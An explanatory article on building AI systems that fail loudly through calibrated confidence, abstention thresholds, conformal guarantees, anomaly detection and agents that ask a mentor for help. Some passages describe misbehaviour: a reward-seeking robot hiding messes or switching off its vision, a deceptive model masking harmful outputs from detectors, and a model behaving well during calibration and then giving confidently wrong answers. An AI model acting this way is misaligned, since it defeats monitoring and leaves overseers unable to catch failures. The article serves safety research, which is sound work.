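# Designing AI systems to fail loudly: calibrated uncertainty, abstention and anomaly detection

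## Silent failures and four ways to make them visible

An AI system fails silently when its wrong or harmful output looks just like good output. It fails loudly when it also gives a signal that someone can act on, such as a refusal to answer, an alarm or a halt. Research on loud failure draws on statistics, software engineering and computer security, and covers systems including chatbots, driverless cars and programs that read medical scans. Most of it concerns four techniques: giving confidence estimates that match how often the system is right, declining to answer, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and detecting abnormal processes inside the system.

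For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each answer was in the requested format and carried no warning, so a user who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt it. The guessing became visible only when the question was repeated. The researchers attribute it to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

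The example is not unusual. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

Conventional software often fails visibly. A program that tries to open a missing file will usually halt with an error message, so its user learns at once that there is no result. Engineers have made this a design rule, called the fail-fast principle. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed outages of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers and argued that a software module should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Programmers achieve this by making the module routinely check its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. Stopping helps keep the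 service running because the fault does not spread and a spare module can take over. Gray also described designs in which each module regularly sends an "I am alive" message, so that a missing message counts as a failure. *Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) applies the principle to everyday programming. It argues that software should fail immediately and visibly, because software that automatically works around its errors fails later in mysterious ways.

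The fail-fast principle does not carry over directly to a language model. A fail-fast check needs a rule that the bad value breaks, but "15 June" is a real date in the right format, so only looking up the birthday would catch the error. Designers therefore have to replace the rule with an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong, and that estimate can also be wrong.

### Ignorance, unfamiliarity and wrong reasons

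An AI system that diagnoses disease from medical scans may err because the scan and the system's training don't settle the diagnosis, or because the scan is unlike anything in its training data. It may also base its answer on something unrelated to the disease.

Calibrated confidence addresses ignorance by showing how unsure a system is. A system is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that checks eye scans for retinal disease. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease do show disease. The probability is useful even when it does not change the diagnosis. A doctor would probably order different follow-up for a patient with a 30% chance of disease than for one with a 0.1% chance, though the program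 would class neither scan as diseased.

A system that can abstain acts on that number. When the chance of error is too high, it declines to give a diagnosis and escalates the scan, passing it to a doctor or to some slower and more trusted process. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the scan reader hands 200 of 1,000 scans to a doctor and misreads 8 of the other 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can reach a very low selective risk by refusing almost everything. Frequent abstention also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are good. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from their questions, coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%, mostly because the models asked for the missing information. The models guessed in the remaining cases, and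 selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Both techniques depend on the confidence estimate, which is least trustworthy when the input is unfamiliar. Rudner and Toner point out that a system that reads medical scans may fail when it moves to a hospital with different equipment, and that good calibration on the first hospital's images does not guarantee good calibration on the second's. One reason is that an ordinary classifier has to divide 100% of its confidence among the answers available to it. A program that reads handwritten postcodes will spread its scores over the ten digits even if the page shows an insect, because it has no "none of the above" option.

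Out-of-distribution detection is meant to fill this gap. It uses a separate score to measure how far an input departs from the data on which developers trained or tested the system, so the scan reader raises an alarm when it receives an image from an unfamiliar scanner. But the system may still read that image correctly, or misread an ordinary one without raising an alarm.

Wrong reasons are harder to see, because they can produce right answers for years. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network could identify the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these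 two sites. The especially influential features included the labels that mark the left or right side of the body. Because the pneumonia rates differ so much, a network can improve its pneumonia score by recognising the hospital.

To test whether networks do this, the researchers built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these sets did better than networks trained on balanced data on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same kind of fault in COVID-19 detection systems, which appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

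Calibration does not protect against this failure. A program that ignored the lungs and assigned every Mount Sinai X-ray a 34.2% chance of pneumonia and every NIH X-ray a 1.2% chance would be perfectly calibrated across those two collections. An out-of-distribution detector would not flag the X-rays either, because they are familiar inputs.

The remaining technique, mechanistic anomaly detection, monitors the system's internal activity. It first records this activity on a trusted set of examples, on which the system is known to behave well. It then flags a new output if different internal processes produced it, for instance if the system based a diagnosis on a hospital label instead of the tissue. The technique depends heavily on the trusted set, because if the system also relied on the label there, the detector will treat that reliance as normal.

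### Thresholds, false alarms and rare failures

Detectors usually give each case a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which someone has to choose. A failure that scores below the threshold is a missed failure, and a harmless case that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with its AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hedging that Sadi and colleagues recorded had an AUROC of 0.56 as a sign of error, so treating "I think" as a warning would have helped a reader very little. AUROC is also used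 for diagnosis, where the bad cases are patients who have the disease. But a respectable AUROC does not show that a system relies on the right evidence. Zech and colleagues found that sorting X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images.

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on a program in clinical use that outlines the liver in CT scans. Three medical readers judged that the program had failed on 13 of 400 scans. The best detector compared the outlines drawn by five versions of the network and treated disagreement as a warning. It had an AUROC of 0.97 and caught all 13 failures, but also flagged about 46 of the 387 good outlines, so roughly one in five alarms was real. A detector based on the network's own confidence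 caught only 7 of the 13 failures.

The researchers then tested the best detector on 100 scans from 69 outside sites. Its AUROC rounded to 1.00, meaning it ranked failures above the other scans almost perfectly, yet it raised about 22 false alarms and 5 true ones. The researchers had set the threshold on scans from their own hospital's database, and it didn't suit the new sites. The exact rates are uncertain because the two test groups included only 18 failures in total. But the distinction matters to anyone installing such a detector, because AUROC measures only the ranking, while the number of false alarms staff must handle also depends on the threshold.

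They also have to live with the base rate, the frequency of true failures among all cases. Suppose a system handles a million cases, of which ten are true failures, and a detector catches 99% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will catch about ten failures (9.9 on average). It will also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless cases, which is about 10,000. The chance that any given alarm is real is

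9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. This detector has an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the figure gives no hint of the problem, because AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which people tend to find surprising. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins, assuming a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even if the software recognised all 20 of those records, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Recognising only 70% of them would lower that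 share to 58%, whereas letting the false alarm rate rise to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

The assumed number of intrusions was his own guess, but the arithmetic holds wherever failures are rare. Such detectors can still be useful. In the million-case example, reviewers would find nearly all the failures by examining about 10,000 cases instead of a million, which may be worthwhile if reviews are quick and failures are serious. But the arithmetic means that alarms for rare failures usually work better for choosing cases to review than for deciding when to halt the system.

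### From accidents to optimizers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is an influential statement of the concern. One of its five problems was how to build systems that recognise when conditions differ from those in training. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in a new environment to perform well often, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person for help. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings give confident but wrong transcriptions of noisy ones. They worried that a medical classifier could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody would flag the case for human inspection, and that safety checks could "fail silently and unpredictably" because they also rely on machine learning.

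A detector's record on ordinary mistakes, such as those caused by an unfamiliar scanner, does not show how well it will work against a capable optimizer, meaning any process that searches well for outcomes that score highly or escape notice. Such an optimizer may in effect make unfamiliar cases look familiar, which a new scanner does not do. An outside attacker, the training process and the model itself may each act as an optimizer working against an alarm.

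An attacker can study the detector and look for inputs it doesn't flag. Axelsson expected attacks on intrusion detectors to increase as the detectors became more common. He also recalled security lore that the time to get past a building's alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

Training can make a model's failures silent without anyone intending it. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that developers in effect optimize test scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and algorithms. If alarms lower the score, this can favour a model that sets off fewer alarms but fails just as often.

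The model itself might also hide failures. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes. It might switch off its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. In each case, the mess remains but the signal that would reveal it is gone. Researchers also worry about a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because this serves aims that it would pursue differently later. Such a model would have a reason to make its harmful outputs look ordinary to any detector monitoring it.

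## What is proved about calibrated confidence and declining to answer

The mathematics of honest confidence began with the problem of scoring forecasters who might misreport their beliefs. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a scoring rule that such forecasters could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Later theorems cover how a system should use its confidence to decide when to abstain, and how to bound the error rate among the answers it gives. The proofs are sound, but their assumptions are easy to break, especially for a capable optimizer.

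### Rewarding honest probabilities

Brier's score is a penalty. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Suppose the true probability is q. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the only forecast that minimises the expected penalty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by setting the derivative to zero. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 50% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

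Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than Brier's rule does. Giving 99% to a wrong answer brings a penalty of 0.98 under Brier's rule, where the maximum is 1, and about 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on which errors matter most.

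A test that only counts right answers doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, because on a yes-or-no question the score depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A model that gives "yes" a 51% chance can report 51% or 99% and expect the same score. And if abstaining scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for confident guessing, and some researchers have tried to remove it by adding a Brier penalty to the training reward.

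Brier's proof assumes that the forecaster's only goal is to minimize the expected penalty. It does not cover a deceptive model that might accept a worse score on a few answers to make people believe them.

### Why calibration is not enough

Nobody can observe the true probability behind a single answer, so researchers check calibration on groups of answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

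ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| **All** | **100** | **71** | **71%** | | **ECE = 0.140** |

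The stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. The model's mean confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 71%, a gap of only 10 points, because underconfidence in the bottom bin cancels out some of the overconfidence in the other two.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still give no help in deciding which answers to withhold. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. One assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The other assigns 90% to 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, and assigns 30% to the other 50 and gets 15 of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Withholding the second model's 50 less confident answers cuts its error rate from 40% to 10%. The first model's confidence gives no basis for choosing, so withholding half of its answers would leave the expected error rate at 40%. The Brier score distinguishes the two, with an average penalty of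 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

How well a system chooses which answers to withhold depends on its confidence ranking, meaning whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Many methods of correcting a model's confidence don't change this ranking. If a designer relabels every 95% as 80% and every 75% as 70%, for example, the answers stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot prove that such a correction cannot improve accuracy at any given coverage (the share of questions the system answers), because the system withholds the same answers as before.

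They also tested temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant. It can slightly reorder answers by confidence, but on image classifiers it improved ECE while barely changing how well the networks abstained. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders answers more, helped most. Correcting the confidence scores is still worthwhile for comparing them with a fixed threshold.

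### How confident is confident enough

C. K. Chow worked out where that threshold should be in papers of 1957 and 1970, the first of them about machines that read characters. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the system should answer. At 70% it is worth 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the system should abstain. With L = 0 the threshold is zero and guessing always pays, as on a test that only counts right answers. An error that costs 99 points calls for 99% confidence. Some tests of language models state the penalty in the question, so that the model can work out the threshold for itself.

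*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes in terms of a rejection cost, c. The system answers only if one class has a probability above 1 − c, so with a cost of 0.2 it answers above 80%. (This is the same as setting L to 4.) The system's confidence only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

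Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, with L = 3, a model that is 80% confident but right only 65% of the time will answer, and will lose 0.4 points per answer on average.

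The rule also assigns the same value to every abstention. If a person takes over the case, however, the value of abstaining depends on how well that person would handle it, so learning when to defer is a separate problem.

### Coverage against selective risk

Often nobody can quantify the harm an error would do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to instead set a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the relationship between selective risk and coverage, the share of cases answered, the risk-coverage trade-off. A researcher can plot this trade-off from test results by sorting the answers from most to least confident and computing the error rate among those kept at each level of coverage, as Phalod (2026) does in *When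 Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured several points on such a curve for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. To estimate its uncertainty, they sampled ten responses to each question and measured how much their meanings differed. Scaled to 1,000 questions, their averages are:

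| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 16.8% |
| 959 | 135 | 14.1% |
| 865 | 80 | 9.2% |
| 661 | 29 | 4.4% |

Abstaining on the 135 most uncertain questions removes 88 errors, or about two for every three questions. Abstaining on the next 204 removes only about 51, or one in four. Chow's 1970 paper explains why the returns diminish. As the confidence threshold rises, the next question the system declines is always the one at the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the answer to that question has a 25% chance of being wrong, so the system gives up about four questions to avoid one error. At 95%, it gives up about twenty.

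Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking the answers. That would be convenient for a deployed system, but it works only if the probabilities are correct. Chow suggested testing the assumptions behind the probabilities by comparing the calculated curve with the measured one.

Even the curve for Qwen2.5-14B is well short of the ideal. Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an oracle that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Qwen2.5-14B got 832 of every 1,000 questions right, so an oracle could answer 832 without error. At 865 answers the oracle would make 33 errors, while Dong and Shinnou measured 80 for the model.

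El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could learn from examples and then never make an error on the cases it answers. Their method keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of those rules give the same answer. Suppose a number counts as "high" if it exceeds some unknown whole-number cut-off, and the training data show that 30 is low and 42 is high. The cut-off could be anything from 30 to 41. All of these cut-offs give the same answer for numbers up to 30 and from 42 upwards, so the system answers those and abstains on 31 to 41. Its answers cannot be wrong, provided the true rule is a cut-off of this kind and the training labels are correct.

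El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that when the list of possible rules is finite, the share of cases on which the system abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. There may be no useful guarantee when the list is infinite. For example, for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, they construct a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on everything. Their proofs hold even if an adversary who knows the learning method picks the hardest distribution, but the adversary has to choose it before training begins, and later cases must come from the same distribution.

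### Guarantees from a calibration set

Conformal prediction needs much weaker assumptions, and does not require the model to be good or its probabilities to be correct. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*.

The designer of a program that diagnoses scans first collects a calibration set of n labelled scans that the program was not trained on. Each scan gets a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the program's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the program gave that diagnosis. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate, α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and sets the threshold to the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new scan, the program lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

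With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds for any number of calibration scans, not just very large samples. A poor program satisfies it by producing long lists, which at least show the doctor that its prediction is uncertain.

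A language model cannot list every acceptable answer to an open-ended question, because there are too many ways to phrase one. Xu and colleagues instead score the uncertainty of the model's own answer and have the model abstain when the score exceeds the threshold. The same ranking argument now determines how often the model answers. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.2, it will answer about 80% of future questions. This rate alone doesn't show how many of the answers are right, so Xu and colleagues add a second step based on Bayes' rule. Suppose the model's answers are right for 60% of all questions, and it gives 80% of all its answers but 93% of its right ones. Then about 70% of the answers it gives are right (0.93 × 0.60 / 0.80).

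This second step treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, so the correctness bound is approximate. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average.

Dong and Shinnou bound the error rate among accepted answers more directly. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a calibration set, marking each answer right or wrong and recording its uncertainty.
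2. Fix a list of K possible thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target, α. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The simpler of their two bounds adds a safety margin of √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where K is the number of thresholds, n is the number of accepted answers, and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails. Suppose K is 10, δ is 5%, and one threshold accepts 1,000 answers with 60 errors. The margin is about 5.1 percentage points, so the bound is 11.1% and the threshold fails a 10% target. With 2,000 accepted answers and the same 6% error rate, the bound falls to 9.6% and the threshold passes.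 Their other bound uses the exact binomial distribution and is tighter, giving about 8% with 1,000 answers. Each bound is wrong with probability at most δ/K, so all K hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The results depended heavily on the model. With the exact bound and a 5% target, the method found a threshold for Qwen2.5-14B in all 100 random splits of the CommonsenseQA data, and the model answered 66% of the test questions. The method never found a threshold for Vicuna-7B, an older model that got 41% of the questions wrong. This is a useful loud failure, because the designer learns before deployment that the system cannot meet the target.

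For Vicuna-13B, the method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those its error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the theorem, in which "unattainable" counts as a success, so a low failure rate is not guaranteed among the runs that do return a threshold. The results suggest that the method usually works, but the proof does not strictly apply to them because Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing δ among them. They argued that this was acceptable because risk changes almost steadily with the threshold.

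On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to a reference answer passed a cut-off of 0.6. The error rate that the method bounds is therefore the rate of answers that fail this check, and some false answers may pass it.

### When the guarantees lapse

Both conformal prediction and Dong and Shinnou's method assume exchangeability. This means, roughly, that if someone shuffled the calibration cases together with future ones, nobody could tell which were which. This assumption fails if the questions become harder, a new group of users arrives or the model changes.

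The guarantee, even when it holds, applies only to the average across all answers. Suppose a medical chatbot has a 5% bound on its error rate. Of its answers, 90% concern routine matters and 2% of those are wrong, while 10% concern drug doses and 32% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the chatbot meets its target despite its high error rate on doses. A designer who foresees the problem can set a separate threshold for dosing questions, given enough labelled examples. A stronger standard, called multicalibration, requires confidence to match the frequency of correct answers within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot cite a proof that achieving it is equivalent to learning to predict one's own errors accurately, which suggests that it is demanding.

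Suppose a hospital ward adopts the chatbot, and half of its answers there are about doses. If the error rate for each kind of question stays the same, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%. The bound no longer holds, but the failure is silent because the threshold has not changed and the confidence scores look normal. Detecting it would require fresh labelled answers from the ward or a separate check for changes in the mix of questions.

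Real shifts can also damage the ranking itself. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted images, and a cancer detector on images from a hospital system that was not in its training data. As the inputs moved further from the training data, accuracy fell further below the oracle's at the same coverage, and the classifiers became confidently wrong. For reasons like these, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its abstention thresholds on held-out data but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for them.

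An attacker can break exchangeability on purpose by repeatedly sending one question that the chatbot answers wrongly with high confidence. The error rate on that traffic is 100%, although the chatbot would still meet its 5% target on new questions from the original source. Dong and Shinnou's proof also requires the model to stay fixed, so the old bound no longer applies after further training. The model must also behave in deployment as it did during calibration. A deceptive model that could distinguish calibration from deployment might answer carefully until the designer had set the threshold, then give wrong answers with enough confidence to pass it.

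## What is proved about agents that ask for help

An agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions, may be unable to recover from a mistake the way a chatbot can when it moves on to the next question, because each of the agent's actions changes the situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot find out which is which without trying one.

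Most learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable. A smaller body of work allows irreversible errors and lets the agent ask for help. Its theorems show that an agent can become nearly as safe as its helper while asking less and less often, provided the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers.

### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that receives inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then observes the right answer. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed a small number δ. The learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, so it cannot succeed by asking forever. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates this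 standard to a setting where the penalty for an error is infinite and the penalty for abstaining is finite. With those penalties, Chow's rule would require 100% confidence before answering.

The simplest general method starts with a finite list of candidate rules. It answers only when all the rules that still fit the evidence agree, and otherwise asks for help. El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier uses the same test, but their guarantee on how often it abstains requires cases from a fixed distribution. This method allows for an adversary who may choose every input, which suits agents because their own actions affect what they see next.

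Suppose a robot faces eight switches and knows that exactly one is dangerous. It has eight candidate rules, each naming a different switch as the dangerous one. At the first switch, seven rules predict "safe" and one predicts "dangerous", so the robot asks. If the answer is "safe", it eliminates the one rule that predicted "dangerous". In the worst case, the robot asks about seven switches, is told "safe" each time, and then knows without asking that the eighth is dangerous. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so with eight rules the robot never needs more than seven questions.

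A learner can need a great many questions to avoid a single dangerous error. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the problem of finding one special case among 2ⁿ possibilities, where the learner may not be sure until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 examples. If exactly one setting of a panel of 20 on-off switches is dangerous, that is 1,048,575 examples. A learner that guessed "safe" whenever it was unsure would make only one error on this panel, but that error would be using the dangerous setting.

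Knowing more about the possible rules can reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts fights unless another is there to prevent them. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so 89 questions are always enough to predict which groups will fight. Noisy answers make more questions necessary. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, their method needs ln(2/δ) / 2ε² flips, or 738 flips for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

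Li and colleagues also show how guessing can hide an error permanently. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network of paths and learns the cost of each section it uses. An agent that fits a plausible formula to these costs estimates that an untried route costs 14, so it keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never learns that the untried one costs 12. A learner that recognises which costs its data don't determine would try the other route and find that it costs less, though exploring this way would not be sensible with dangerous switches.

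### Agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step, it does the following:

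1. It shortlists the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward across the shortlist.
3. It samples one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do there.
4. It defers to the mentor if that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

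Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program within set limits on time and memory could recognise it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. The other constant, c, comes from an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. It is the prior probability of that world divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays on the shortlist, and any plan that would cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another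 plan or defers.

The designers do not have to describe E in advance, which is valuable when nobody can list every possible disaster. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 10%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999%. Watching the mentor first would help by raising the probability of the true world. The theorem also limits welcome novelties as much as disasters, and it does not prevent the mentor from causing E. Cohen and Hutter do not show how quickly the questions decline, and the agent can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of worlds.

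In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. They assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, copying it in another adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two. They define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run minus the agent's.

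The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 equally common types, and knowing the safe action for one type reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 types unexplored and guesses wrongly on about half of them. Over a million steps, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is far below 1 in 10,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

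The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where errors are harmless. The agent normally follows a standard learning algorithm, which gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. Before acting, it asks for help unless the mentor chose the same action in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one. The learning algorithm keeps wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. Regret and the rate of asking then both approach zero as the run gets longer.

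The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, and reduces the number of questions. Over T steps, the number is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of steps with a question therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share over 1 million steps | Share over 1 billion steps |
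|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The table shows how the bound scales, not how often a real agent would ask. With ten dimensions, a run must be about four million times longer to halve the share, because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent initial data could greatly improve it. They also note that their agent must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.

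### A guardrail based on the probability of harm

A mentor has to be available whenever the agent needs one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an automatic guardrail that blocks a proposed action if its estimate of the probability of harm is too high.

One of the guardrail's theories of the world is right, but it is unknown which. If the guardrail follows the majority and the right theory is in the minority, it may approve a harmful action. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory would be safe, but one absurd theory could then block everything. The proposed solution is to use the highest estimate among the reasonably plausible theories.

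In symbols, let H = 1 mean that harm occurs, x the proposed action and its context, D the data so far, and τ* the true theory. The bound is

P(H = 1 | x, D, τ*) ≤ max P(H = 1 | x, D, τ), taken over all τ in S.

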